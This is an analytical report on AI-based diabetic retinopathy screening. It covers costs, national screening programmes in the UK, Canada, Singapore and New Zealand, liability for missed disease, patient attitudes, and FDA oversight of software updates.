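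*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR, according to its maker. If each did 520 tests a year, the average the four health centres eventually reached, the total would be about 520,000, or 1.3% of the 40.1 million Americans with diabetes. Other companies' products would add to that, so Abràmoff's 2% is plausible.

In the 2019–2023 analysis, patients who had AI screening were more likely to be referred to an ophthalmologist and to have disease that an OCT scan confirmed. According to the review, this suggests that the software finds disease that would otherwise go unnoticed. But clinics may have used it on people who had skipped their eye exams for years and were more likely to have retinopathy.

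Money is part of the reason for the low numbers. Juan Ding, an optometrist at the University of Massachusetts, named poor image quality as the main obstacle but also listed high upfront costs and negotiations with insurers, according to ADA Meeting News' *Specialists explain how to maximize impact of AI-enabled diabetes-related retinopathy screening*. More broadly, uncertain payment leads hospitals to buy AI for administrative work, where the savings are more reliable, according to Bettelheim's *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (2026).

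Medicare is reconsidering how it pays for medical AI. In November 2026 it recognised software as a medical service for payment purposes, and CMS published an eight-page plan that proposes paying for results in areas including screening. CMS has not yet settled how to value individual AI services. Paying for results in retinal screening could reward clinics when a flagged patient sees a specialist, which neither CPT 92229 nor HEDIS does. Bettelheim also notes that Medicare might keep paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that no longer need much of it. The risk for the eye exam is slightly different, because its rate includes no doctor's labour and is based on a comparison with contact lenses.

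### A Canadian clinic and its patients' costs

Cost studies reach different answers depending on whose costs they count. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes an example published in 2026 by Di Matteo, Whitestone and Bhambhwani. Between December 2022 and October 2023, a clinic in Thunder Bay, Ontario, used EyeArt to screen 202 people with diabetes, whose average age was 71. The software could not give a result for 13 of them and flagged 42 others, so 55 people (27%) needed an ophthalmologist. The researchers compared the cost with the hypothetical cost of the family doctor sending all the patients to an ophthalmologist.

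| Canadian dollars per 100 patients | AI exam in the clinic | Everyone sent to an ophthalmologist |
|---|---|---|
| AI exam fees | 5,686 | 0 |
| Ophthalmologists' fees | 2,233 | 8,240 |
| Patients' and carers' time, lost income and travel | 5,729 | 19,998 |
| Total | 13,648 | 28,238 |
| Cost per diagnosed case | 620 | 1,284 |

The AI exam costs 52% less per diagnosed case, but about 98% of the saving goes to patients and their carers, who avoid a trip that costs them about C$200 on average. More than a third of the patients brought someone with them. The health system saves C$321 per 100 patients, or 4%, excluding the cost of the camera, which the researchers treated as already paid for. For 202 patients, it saves about C$650, much less than a camera costs in a year.

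Canada has no billing code for an autonomous eye exam, so the researchers converted the American Medicare rate into Canadian dollars, which gave C$56.86. An ophthalmologist visit costs the health system C$82.40, so starting with an AI exam saves money only if fewer than 31% of patients are then referred to an ophthalmologist. The sites using Google's software in Thailand referred 31.5%, and at the Israeli clinic that used AEYE-DS, 34% of patients were either flagged or left without a result. At those rates, AI exams at an Ontario clinic would cost the health system more than sending everyone to an ophthalmologist.

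If the exam cost half as much and a third of patients also needed an OCT scan, the AI route would cost C$506 per diagnosed case, 62% less than the alternative. A Canadian health ministry could plausibly negotiate half-price exams because it would be buying for a whole province.

Judging by the totals, the researchers seem to have counted the same 22 cases per 100 patients in both scenarios, with a case meaning a person the software flagged. Nobody checked the software's accuracy. False alarms would raise the cost of each real case without changing the 52%, because both scenarios use the same number of cases. Missed cases would count against the AI exam, because an ophthalmologist might have found them.

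The other large assumption is that everyone sent to an ophthalmologist goes. If only half went, the health system would spend C$4,120 per 100 patients on the traditional route, against C$7,919 for the AI exam. The AI exam would cost almost twice as much but find about twice as many cases, so the public cost per case would be similar. That would be reasonable value for a ministry that wants to find more disease, but it would not cut the budget. American insurers face the same choice between saving money and finding more disease, because most of the extra people tested when a clinic has a camera would otherwise have cost the insurer nothing that year.

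### When people are cheaper than software

Singapore's national programme photographs the eyes of between 120,000 and 200,000 people with diabetes a year at 23 public clinics. A 2020 modelling study compared three ways of reading the pictures. According to ADA Meeting News, the average cost per patient was $77 for human graders alone, $66 for software alone, and $62 for software with human graders checking whatever it flags or cannot decide. At $15 less per patient than human graders alone, the combined method would save about $15 million a year once Singapore has the million people with diabetes it expects by 2050.

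Singapore had developed SELENA+ for this purpose, but people were still grading all the images in 2025, according to Colin Tan, who runs a reading centre for the programme. The programme planned to adopt the combined arrangement, in which graders would see 23% of the cases. A national programme can make this change without a fee per test, but it needs confidence that the cheaper method is safe.

Software alone probably cost more than the combination because, without graders to check the flagged pictures, every false alarm uses up a specialist's appointment.

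The combined arrangement saves money only if the software costs less than the grading it replaces. If the software sends a fraction *f* of cases to graders and grading costs *g* per case, the software must cost less than (1 − *f*) × *g* per case. The table uses the 23% from Singapore and the shares that EyeArt and NEC sent to graders in London, with two assumed grading costs.

| Share of cases that people still read | Highest worthwhile software price if grading costs $5 | If grading costs $1 |
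|---|---|---|
| 23% (Singapore) | $3.85 | $0.77 |
| 48% (EyeArt, London) | $2.58 | $0.52 |
| 73% (NEC, London) | $1.33 | $0.27 |

All of these prices are far below $25 a test. At American rates, triage software would not save money for a programme with efficient graders, and in a country with low wages even a dollar a test may be too much. Software with low specificity has to be cheaper still, and NEC's would have to cost about half as much as EyeArt's to be worth buying. Such software can still save labour, though. *Artificial intelligence for early detection of diabetes mellitus complications via retinal imaging* notes that the developers of IDx-DR's forerunner expected it to halve the graders' work, even though its specificity was only 59.4%.

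Autonomous software is even harder to justify on cost where good graders are available. Suppose a specialist's appointment costs $100, grading costs $5 a person, and false alarms are as common per person as they were per eye in the 2017 Singapore study (about 81 per 1,000 for the software and seven per 1,000 for the graders). Screening with graders would then cost $5.70 a person, including $0.70 for false alarms. The software's false alarms alone would cost $8.10 a person, so graders would be cheaper even if the software were free.

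The calculation is different where there are no graders, or where graders can take ten weeks to return results, as they could in Thailand. There the alternative may be no useful test, and the programme has to decide how much it will pay to find a case. Cost-effectiveness models usually express the benefit as years of healthy life gained, and many leave out whether patients reach a specialist. The same review cites models in which automated and partly automated screening were more cost-effective than human grading. Roomasa Channa, an ophthalmologist at the University of Wisconsin, told the ADA Meeting News audience that cost-effectiveness depends on how common the disease is, how accurate the software is, the size of the health system and whether a person checks the result.

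## Why have national screening programmes moved slowly?

England first considered automating part of its diabetic eye screening in 2019, but people still grade every photograph. Scotland has used software since 2011. Both countries already have national screening programmes, so unlike many American clinics, they don't need software to reach patients. Software could mainly save graders' time, but adopting it would change a service that already works.

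### The English pathway and the 2024 proposal

In England, each set of photographs is first read by one grader. Sets that show proliferative disease, or that the grader cannot read, go straight to a referral outcome grader, who confirms where the patient should go next. Another grader, who does not know the first result, re-reads all the other sets with any retinopathy or maculopathy, and a random 10% of those with neither. If the two disagree, an arbitration grader decides.

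In 2024, the UK National Screening Committee received a proposal to replace the first grader with software. Second graders would read every image set that the software flagged or could not read, and the same 10% sample of the rest. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) also discusses using the software as a filter, so that first graders would read only the sets it passed on.

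The table applies these arrangements to the 201,438 visits in the London comparison of eight products.

| Arrangement | Sets read by first graders | Sets read by second graders | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 200,000 | 75,000 | 275,000 |
| EyeArt as a filter | 110,000 | 60,000 | 170,000 |
| EyeArt replaces the first grader | 0 | 110,000 | 110,000 |
| NEC replaces the first grader | 0 | 155,000 | 155,000 |
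| MONA replaces the first grader | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

*Calculated from the London counts and rounded to the nearest 5,000. The sums assume that first graders' grades match the final ones, and they leave out arbitration and referral outcome grading.*

Replacing the first grader with EyeArt would cut the total number of readings by about 60%, but give second graders over 40% more to read. NEC would double their work. MONA would save the most labour, but it missed far more referable disease.

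### Scotland's software and its human graders

Scotland's grading software, iGradingM, reads the single photograph of each eye and removes the sets of photographs in which it finds no disease. Up to three levels of human graders read the rest. The software looks for features that engineers chose in advance, such as microaneurysms. Macdonald and colleagues call it rules-based, while the 2026 review for the UK National Screening Committee calls it machine learning.

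That review describes a test that Fleming and colleagues published in 2024. They ran iGradingM on 743 images from the Scottish programme's quality checks and compared its results with 46,443 readings of such images by Scottish graders. A panel of seven to nine ophthalmologists supplied the reference standard. The target was any retinopathy or an unreadable image.

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
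|---|---|---|
| iGradingM alone | 93.0% | 61.9% |
| iGradingM, then up to three levels of human graders | 92.8% | 90.0% |
| Human graders | 95.8% | 75.3% |

The software missed about seven in 100 positive images, and the human graders missed about four. Having people check the images the software flagged removed most of its false alarms. This check could not recover the images it missed, because nobody looks at those the software has cleared. The software alone missed 41 images, and the whole pathway missed 42.

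These figures probably overstate the misses in ordinary use, since the organisers deliberately included difficult images. Many of the missed images may also have shown only one or two microaneurysms, which would not have led to a referral. The comparison with human graders is still a reason for caution. Scotland accepted a program that finds slightly less disease than its graders do because it saves them time.

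Automation was also easier to install in Scotland because all its screening runs on one national software system, while England uses two suppliers. Having a single system can't be the whole explanation, because Wales and Northern Ireland also have one and neither has automated its grading.

England has learned little from Scotland's experience. Reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee reported in 2021 that iGradingM performed well, but they found little evidence on how the Scottish programme had introduced and used it. In that year's consultation, a statistician who had worked on retinopathy for 33 years said, "We have no independent evidence from Scotland."

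### Why the committee said no in 2021

The UK National Screening Committee judges screening programmes against 20 published criteria, but a change to an existing programme has to meet only the ones it affects. According to the committee's *Major programme modification* (2021), the first proposal met the criteria on accuracy and failed the others. The 2026 review reached much the same conclusion, although it did not reassess social and ethical questions.

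| What the committee asks | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the test accurate, with an agreed cut-off? | Met | Met for some products |
| Do good trials show that the programme reduces harm? | Not met | Not met |
| Is it acceptable to patients, the public and staff? | Not met | Not reviewed |
| Is it good value for money? | Not met | Not met |

The reviewers in 2021 thought that the EyeArt 2.1 software might be safe and better value than human grading. But researchers had tested it, like its rivals, as a single reader. No study had used such software in the English screening pathway and compared the final results with those of the existing pathway.

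The cost evidence was also hard to use. Macdonald and colleagues describe a 2016 English study by Tufail and colleagues, who found that two products saved money but were "less effective" than people. Tufail's team measured effectiveness as the share of patients who got a correct result from the grading step, so a false alarm counted as a failure even though another grader might correct it before the patient was told. The committee wanted a new analysis that followed patients for more than a year.

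The UK National Screening Committee contacted 59 organisations and individuals about the 2021 decision and received six responses. The main argument was over what the software should detect. Peter Scanlon, clinical lead of the English programme, wanted it to separate people with no retinopathy from everyone else, so that graders would still see every image showing disease. Software that detects only referable disease would save more labour, but it would also clear people with early damage.

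Early damage can affect when a patient is next photographed. According to Macdonald and colleagues, England offers a two-year interval only to people with no retinopathy at two visits in a row. The 2026 review also includes people with background retinopathy, but the stricter rule fits the consultees' concern. Under the stricter rule, software that missed a few microaneurysms could wrongly delay a patient's next screening from one year to two.

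### What evidence the committee wants

The committee agreed in 2021 that products with acceptable accuracy should go through a staged introduction, with a fixed end date and a report on the results. It also promised guidance on the evidence it needed, which Macdonald and colleagues supplied in 2025. They describe a sequence of studies:

1. Independent researchers run several products on stored images from a whole screening population, and compare them with the programme's own graders. The images must include enough people of different ages and ethnic groups to reveal differences in accuracy.
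2. The software runs alongside a live programme, but nobody acts on its results. This can expose technical faults that don't appear on a research server.
3. The programme acts on the results, and researchers compare the whole pathway with and without the software. They could randomise patients or screening centres, or have centres switch over one after another.

The last stage does not have to show that fewer people go blind, because researchers can model the effect on sight from what the pathway finds and whom it refers. Macdonald and colleagues also suggest designing the trial so that it can lead directly into a national roll-out if the results are good.

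A separate consensus exercise in 2025 produced a specification for products that England might buy. It requires sensitivity for sight-threatening disease to be at least as high as in current practice, and specificity to be high enough to improve the service. It sets no minimum figure for either.

### The review of March 2026

The new reviewers found 72 articles on accuracy and focused on seven studies from the UK and similar countries, which contained 25 comparisons between software and human graders. The software's sensitivity was higher than the graders' in ten comparisons, similar in six and lower in nine. Its specificity was lower in 12 of the 17 comparisons that reported it. All seven studies had at least one serious design weakness.

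The three products that matched human sensitivity in London (EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC) did so in each ethnic and age group. The English programme treats specificity below 80% as a warning sign in its graders, and Remidio was the only one of the eight products to reach both 80% specificity and 85% sensitivity. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers still preferred the three more sensitive products. Their high sensitivity suits triage, but their lower specificity reduces the saving that prompted the proposal.

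The reviewers based their assessment of clinical effect mainly on four before-and-after studies, three American and one Spanish. In rural Maine, a practice that installed EyeArt went from screening a slightly smaller share of its patients than a neighbouring practice to screening a much larger share, with 2.8 times the odds of a test. The reviewers thought this gain came from added capacity and was unlikely to transfer to the UK. They also doubted that the higher attendance that follows an immediate result would transfer, because a flagged patient in the UK would still wait for a human grader. Much of the best evidence for autonomous systems is therefore of little use to a programme that would use AI for triage.

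A literature search found no British cost study published since 2020. It found five from Brazil, China and the United States, but the search criteria, set in advance, excluded foreign studies because wages and referral costs would differ from Britain's.

They recommended an in-service evaluation, a trial within the live programme to collect the missing evidence. It would test the software either in place of the first grader or as a filter, and measure accuracy, costs, workload and referrals at different centres. As a precaution, the programme could temporarily send more than 10% of cleared sets to human graders. With EyeArt and the London numbers, each additional 10% would add about 10,000 readings.

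The UK National Screening Committee's consultation on the review closed on 3 August 2026. The committee appears not to have made a decision by early December, so the official position is still that the UK should not add automated grading.

### Why others read the same data as a case for deployment

The leader of the London research team is more enthusiastic, reporting in Digital Health's *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease* that AI can detect sight-threatening disease with 96% to 99% accuracy, in seconds rather than minutes. Devansh Tandon, a junior doctor who was not one of the researchers, goes further in *Keeping an Eye on Diabetes* (2026), calling the case for using the software in England "now compelling".

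Part of the difference comes from which figures they choose. The 96% to 99% range roughly matches the eight products' sensitivity for the more severe grades, but it leaves out their weaker results on milder referable disease and their false alarms. The results will reassure readers who mainly fear missed proliferative disease, but anyone who has to staff the second round of grading will want to know which product England would buy.

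The larger difference is that the London researchers set out to measure what the software detects. Running it on stored images is the right way to do that, but it can't show what second graders would do with the image sets it sent them, or what the new pathway would cost. The researchers know this, and two of them, lead author Alicja Rudnicka and Adnan Tufail, helped write the 2025 statement that calls for live trials.

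The committee's argument against immediate national use is stronger than the argument for it, but there is little reason to delay the live trial. More work on stored images would not answer the remaining questions, and the committee had already accepted the idea of a staged trial in 2021. Five years later, its reviewers found no study comparing the final grades from a software-first pathway with those from the current one.

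### How graders react, and other obstacles

By the London figures, about 18% of the sets that second graders now read show no retinopathy, and in the new pathway, where EyeArt would read the sets first, the share would be about 41%. Graders might tire of the false alarms, or they might trust the software and begin to see disease that isn't there. Macdonald and colleagues call this second effect anchoring, and suggest that hiding the software's verdict could reduce it. But graders would still know that the software had flagged about nine in ten of the sets they read.

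In a Spanish screening programme, four general practitioners differed widely in how often they followed referral advice from an AI tool called NaIA-RD. They nearly always agreed with it when it advised against referral, but when it advised referral, their agreement ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. As a group, they passed 13% fewer patients to the ophthalmologist who graded next, yet the share of all screened patients called in for an eye examination rose from 3.1% to 4.7%. The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers think the doctors may have been choosing patients better, but disease could also have become more common.

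Two experts consulted by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on new technology, warned in its *Expert comments* that AI might find more retinopathy and send more people to hospital eye services. English hospitals are already slow to see urgent referrals. One of the experts thought AI might also cost more at first.

Macdonald and colleagues suggest that IT should be a smaller problem than it sounds. The products in the London study usually took less than ten seconds per set of images and were ready to run on cloud servers. Each would still need a tested connection to the software that invites patients, stores images and issues results. Macdonald and colleagues want a common standard for these connections, which would also make it easier for the NHS to change supplier.

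Companies keep updating the software, which also makes it harder to buy. The 2021 reviewers assessed EyeArt 2.1, and by the time of the London study the product was at version 3.0.0. A programme that buys a tested version needs a rule for when to retest updates. It also has to decide who may use patients' images and how to protect them, which accuracy studies do not address.

Graders' concerns are another factor. The English programme produces almost 13 million images a year. Tandon reports that staff worry about losing their jobs, being measured against AI and needing more training. Both staff and patients prefer software to do the first reading and people to take the difficult cases. The 2024 proposal is close to this, so opposition may be milder than the worries suggest.

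### New Zealand's proof of concept

These obstacles combined in a small project in New Zealand. Pacific peoples there have low screening rates, partly because screening usually means travelling to a hospital centre during working hours. A pilot took portable cameras to seven primary care practices in Pacific communities and trained lay health workers, called kaiāwhina, to use them. Software would help grade the photographs and identify people who needed to see a specialist quickly.

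*Implementation of artificial intelligence in healthcare in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Dobson, Jin and Whittaker, 2026) describes the problems a pilot in seven practices had over 18 months. The local screening system could not share images with other services, so the digital team built a workaround that would not have coped with a larger project. A second solution required a contract with a large multinational company, as well as privacy and security reviews that were out of proportion to such a small pilot. The team had to complete the reviews in case the project expanded. Some grading was still on paper, and staff had to enter each patient's next appointment by hand.

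New Zealand has its own grading scale, which does not correspond directly to the American and British scales that most companies use. The team tried two commercial products on stored New Zealand images and found problems related to the pigmentation of the retina, even though the developers of one had used New Zealand data. The pictures also had to be good enough for the software, and patients sometimes had to return for another session. The kaiāwhina needed several weeks of on-site help, which the team had not planned for, before they felt confident.

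Some staff feared for their jobs, while others expected more work because earlier IT projects had added to their workload. Old disputes between departments made cooperation harder. Patients had to be told that software might read their images, but many knew so little about AI that the team could not be sure their consent was informed.

Dobson and colleagues ran or advised the project, and they give no accuracy figures or patient numbers, so readers can't tell from their account which obstacle caused the longest delay. They think a full national launch without the pilot would probably have failed. Most of the problems they list would have arisen even with a perfect algorithm. England would avoid some of them because it has trained photographers, national grading rules and electronic records of every screening visit. But it would have to connect the software to a programme that invites over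 three million people a year, and a fault there would affect far more patients.

### Programmes that already use AI

Fewer national programmes rely on AI than lists of early adopters suggest. People were still grading all of Singapore's screening images in 2025, although Dobson and colleagues list the country alongside Scotland as an early adopter.

The largest published example of AI eye screening in India, Google's software in Tamil Nadu, runs through the Aravind hospital group's network rather than a national programme. Thailand has a national programme, but a specialist checked every image when Google tested its software there, so the trial did not show how much labour the software could save.

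In 2021, reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee identified Portugal as the other country already using such software in its screening. Its system, RetmarkerSR, also looks for hand-picked features. In the later London comparison, the same company's Retmarker had the lowest sensitivity for referable disease of the eight products. London may have tested a different version from Portugal's, and the patients and cameras were different. Still, neither Portugal's system nor Scotland's is among the products that the 2026 reviewers judged to be as sensitive as human graders. If either country had waited for the evidence that England now wants, it might not have chosen the same software.

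## Who is responsible when the software misses a disease?

Any clinic or programme that uses the software, including Scotland's, will send home some people who have an eye disease. The software may miss retinopathy that it should have caught, as it did for 25 of the 198 people with more-than-mild disease in the IDx-DR trial. It may also clear someone who has glaucoma, macular degeneration or a tumour in the eye, which its developers did not build it to find. The developer, the clinic and the doctor could share the blame differently for each kind of error.

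### Other diseases in the same photograph

People who grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy often find signs of other conditions. In one American state, graders read 10,540 adequate examinations from clinics for poorer patients and found signs unrelated to diabetes in 11.5% of them, according to *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network*. The most common were suspected macular degeneration (5.0%) and signs of glaucoma (2.5%). By comparison, 7.1% of examinations showed moderate or worse retinopathy. Some of the other findings were only suspicions, but software that reports only on retinopathy would leave them all out.

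In *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening*, Dias, Andrade and colleagues (2026) measured how much such software overlooks in eye photographs of 38 residents of a São Paulo shelter for older people, 15 of whom had confirmed diabetes. A retina specialist found abnormalities in 70 of the 76 eyes, mostly suspected glaucoma or a clouded lens, and saw no diabetic retinopathy in any eye clear enough to grade. EyerMaps, a program trained to find retinopathy, classified 52 of the 70 abnormal eyes as normal.

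This was not a fair test of EyerMaps at its intended task, but it shows that a normal result can mean little as a general eye check. Staff would have done no worse by picking eyes at random than by using the software's flags to decide whom to see first, because 82% of the flagged eyes were abnormal, compared with 92% of all the eyes. Dias and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the software could help with this decision, citing the 82% figure.

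Software catches some other diseases by accident because they also cause bleeding in the retina. *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™* describes three New Zealand patients with a blocked retinal vein whom THEIA flagged as having significant retinopathy. In *AI in the Shadows*, a study of 98 cancer patients, software flagged ten people for diabetic retinopathy, eight of whom had retinal damage from leukaemia. These patients would at least reach a specialist. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, usually without much bleeding, so software is less likely to catch it by accident. *Ocular biomarkers* reports that less thoroughly trained networks caught more of the other diseases, so developers who reduce false alarms may also reduce these accidental catches.

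### How an all-clear becomes an eye exam

Digital Diagnostics (formerly IDx) warns in its *Indications for Use* that its software does not screen for glaucoma, and that people with diabetes may be at higher risk of glaucoma and should see an eye care provider. But patients mostly see the all-clear and the advice to come back in a year. Cleveland Clinic's *AI-Powered Fundus Cameras Diagnose Diabetic Retinopathy* says that patients there without retinopathy go back to their usual doctor and have another AI test a year later.

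The insurer's records can add to the confusion. Digital Diagnostics advertises on its product page, *LumineticsCore®*, that the test "closes HEDIS care gap", meaning that it counts as the yearly eye exam in insurers' quality scores. A clinic that relies on those scores then has no reason to remind the patient to see an optometrist. Patients who have the AI test instead of a full eye exam miss the glaucoma check that a full exam usually includes, which consists of a pressure measurement and a look at the optic nerve.

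The researchers who tested EyeArt recommended that patients with blurred vision or a high risk of glaucoma also have a general eye examination, as Review of Optometry's *DR Screening Using AI Comparable to Retinal Specialists* reports. One primary care facility went further by having people re-read every image and count other retinal disease as a positive result, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023).

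### Who could be liable

In an American malpractice case, the patient has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a competent doctor would have, and that this caused harm. No court appears to have ruled on a case in which an autonomous eye exam missed a disease. AJMC (2026) reports that no federal statute divides responsibility between doctors and AI systems, and that doctors are often held responsible.

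An autonomous exam fits this law badly, because the family doctor never reads the photograph and usually could not grade it. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports that Abràmoff and others argue that the developer should be liable if the clinic used the product properly and within its label. His company, Digital Diagnostics, states in its *Company Overview* that it assumes liability for the performance of its algorithms. *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Training in Medical Education* reports that an autonomous retinopathy system carried malpractice insurance by 2019. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement exceptional, so clinics buying other products should check the contract.

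Even with such a promise, a patient might struggle to win. Software with 87% sensitivity misses about one case in eight even when it works as the FDA cleared it to, so a single miss does not prove that anything went wrong. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a developer could be liable for negligence if, for example, it tested the software on the images used to train it. The developer could also be in breach of contract if the product fell short of the promised accuracy. Proving either would take data from many patients. Developers can negotiate a cap on what they owe the clinic. Product liability law could make a patient's case easier, but American courts have been reluctant to apply it to medical AI software, according to *Behind the mask*.

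Saenz and colleagues, who include Abràmoff, think doctors who follow well-tested software are fairly safe from liability. In an analysis they cite, a doctor risks liability in only two of eight situations: ignoring correct advice to give standard care, and following wrong advice to depart from it. In experiments, mock jurors often excused the doctor in the second situation. For eye exams, this suggests that a doctor who fails to refer a patient flagged by the software faces more legal risk than one who passes on a false all-clear.

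When a clinician reads the photograph with the software's help, most legal experts hold the clinician responsible for the final decision, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. If using the software becomes standard care, the clinician may eventually also risk liability for ignoring it. The table applies these arguments to four situations.

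| What went wrong | Autonomous exam | Clinician also reads the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses retinopathy in a patient it is approved for | Developer, if it has accepted liability; otherwise unclear | Clinician |
| Software flags retinopathy but nobody refers the patient | Doctor or clinic | Clinician |
| Clinic tests someone outside the approved use, such as a patient with floaters | Clinic | Clinician or clinic |
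| Patient has glaucoma | Doctor or clinic, if they presented the test as a full eye exam | Clinician, if a competent reader would have noticed it |

*These are the likeliest answers under the arguments above. Courts have not tested them.*

Triage is hard to categorise because a clinician is involved but never sees the images that the software clears. If the software misses a disease, a claim would probably be against the organisation that chose it. Britain has no statute on who is liable. Burton (2025), in *Potential legal issues arising from the use of artificial intelligence*, expects a court to ask whether a reasonable health professional would have relied on the software in the same way.

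The closest lawsuit is outside eye care. Rock Health's *Doctor Who?* reports that a Florida man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT told him to wait when he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lung. OpenAI says its health product supports professional care and does not replace it. Digital Diagnostics, by contrast, sells its product as a diagnosis, so a ruling on ChatGPT might not settle much about liability for eye exams.

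#### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems for screening or diagnosis must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses, and should carry insurance. It also holds that doctors who had no reason to doubt a product should not be liable for its performance. The association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) reprints the policy. The policy is not law, but doctors can use it in negotiations.

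In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) took a harder line against autonomous AI. It announced in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions on its own. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the AMA wants autonomous tools, including diagnostic ones, to work at the direction of the treating physician. The AMA's two positions are in tension, because the more a doctor directs the tool, the weaker the argument that only the developer should pay for its mistakes.

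An older part of the policy is also hard to apply to eye exams. With few exceptions, it calls for a physician who could provide the same service without AI to be able to overrule the software. Family doctors would buy the software because most of them can't grade a retinal photograph themselves, so most wouldn't qualify to overrule it.

### What patients think

*Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Rustam, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 100 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins eye clinics in Baltimore. Staff photographed each person's eyes with the handheld AEYE-DS system, then asked 18 questions aloud.

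| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I was satisfied with the AI screening | 92% |
| I am comfortable with AI as part of the eye exam | 76% |
| I would trust AI more if a doctor supervised it | 83% |
| I would trust the AI's result as much as a trained professional's | 51% |
| AI screening can replace a doctor's visit | 31% |
| Doctors will always be responsible for diagnosing | 94% |

*The statements are paraphrased. The paper's age-group counts for the second row add up to 82 people, so 76% is uncertain.*

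The most important finding for liability is that nearly everyone (94%) believed a doctor would remain responsible, even though an autonomous system gives its result without one. Patients who believe this may trust an all-clear more than they should and be surprised to learn that no doctor looked at the image.

Other answers were less consistent. About six in ten people preferred getting results sooner with AI, and about as many preferred a human-led programme even with a longer wait, so roughly a quarter or more must have agreed with both. In a 2018 pilot, 96 patients tried both methods, and 78% preferred the automated one, which gave results on the spot instead of within two weeks (*Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model*).

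Only five of the 20 Black participants in Baltimore said they would trust the AI as much as a professional, compared with 14 of 31 White and 18 of 24 Hispanic participants. The groups are small, but the difference is worth following up because Black patients had one of the largest gains in testing when Johns Hopkins installed IDx-DR. All the participants were already attending an eye clinic and had a full examination at the same visit, so the survey is weak evidence about people who skip eye examinations, who could benefit most from the software. The makers of the camera and software supplied the equipment, and the researchers asked the questions, which may have encouraged polite answers.

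### Watching the software after release

The FDA collects reports of harm and malfunction from device companies. *TPLC*, its public record for each type of device, lists one report for retinal diagnostic software, from 2025. The report is coded "Glaucoma" and "Intraocular Pressure Increased", with no account of what happened. It could concern a patient whose glaucoma went unnoticed after an AI test, but the codes aren't enough to establish that, or that the software was at fault.

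One report is far too few to reflect how often the software misses disease. If 2% of Americans with diabetes have an AI exam in a year, that is about 800,000 people. If 12% of them have more-than-mild retinopathy, as in AEYE Health's trials, and the software misses one case in ten, it would miss nearly 10,000 people a year. Most would notice no symptoms at the time, and when an eye specialist eventually found the disease, few people would connect it to an old test. Doctors' offices, where many of these exams happen, also have no legal duty to report missed cases.

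A better method is for people to re-read a sample of the images that the software cleared, as Google's partners did in India. In the example of 1,000 people screened, ten of the 820 people cleared have referable disease. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, that number would double to 20. An auditor would need to re-read the images of about 800 cleared patients to have a good chance of noticing the change. A clinic that does 520 tests a year would take almost two years to clear that many patients, so companies or large hospital groups would have to pool their results.

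Estimates of how often software misses disease can depend heavily on checking every patient. In an Italian study by Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, an ophthalmologist read the photographs of 1,051 patients without knowing the software's results. The software had flagged all 25 patients found to have referable retinopathy, and the ophthalmologist found none among 780 patients it had cleared. Another 15 cleared patients had no complete report from the ophthalmologist. Sensitivity would be 96% if one of them had referable disease and 63% if all 15 did.

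The product, DAIRET, is an Italian version of Retmarker, which found only 84% of referable cases in London. The Italian and London studies are hard to compare because the Italian ophthalmologist did not grade macular disease, which accounted for most of Retmarker's misses in London. The Italian study also had no severe cases, so it can't show whether the software would catch them.

Performance can drift even if nobody changes the software. In the Italian study, specificity was lower in people under 65 and in those with type 1 diabetes, so a clinic whose patients became younger would see more false alarms. A new camera can also cause problems. In Oslo, researchers had to exclude 25 people because EyeArt could not analyse pictures from a wide-field camera, according to *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*. That failure is easy to spot, but a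 camera whose pictures the software accepts and reads less well would be more dangerous, which is one reason Digital Diagnostics limits its product to a single camera model.

### When the software changes

In the United States, a company that makes a significant change to its software normally has to apply for a new clearance, which took 269 days for IDx-DR's 2022 update. The company can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result each must reach. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can later make those changes without applying again.

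For example, a company might plan to retrain its software on pictures from a new camera. The plan could require at least 87% sensitivity on 300 new patients with the disease before the company releases the update. A change outside the plan, such as adding glaucoma detection, would still need a new application.

No company in this category has such a plan for its latest cleared product. *K213037 IDx-DR v2.3*, *K223357 EyeArt v2.2.0* and *K240058 AEYE-DS* list none, and neither does the FDA record for iPredict-DR, cleared in July 2026. Plans are more common in other categories. The applications for 12 of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026 mentioned one, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026).

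Every update, with or without a plan, makes the product on sale less like the version tested in the trial that supported it. EyeArt's 2023 American clearance covered version 2.2.0, so the London figures for 3.0.0 may not apply to an American clinic's copy. Testing IDx-DR's 2022 update on the 2017 trial's participants was a reasonable check that the software had not become worse on those patients, but it could not show how the new version would perform on others. A trial's pictures, like the Messidor-2 collection, also become less informative each time developers reuse them.

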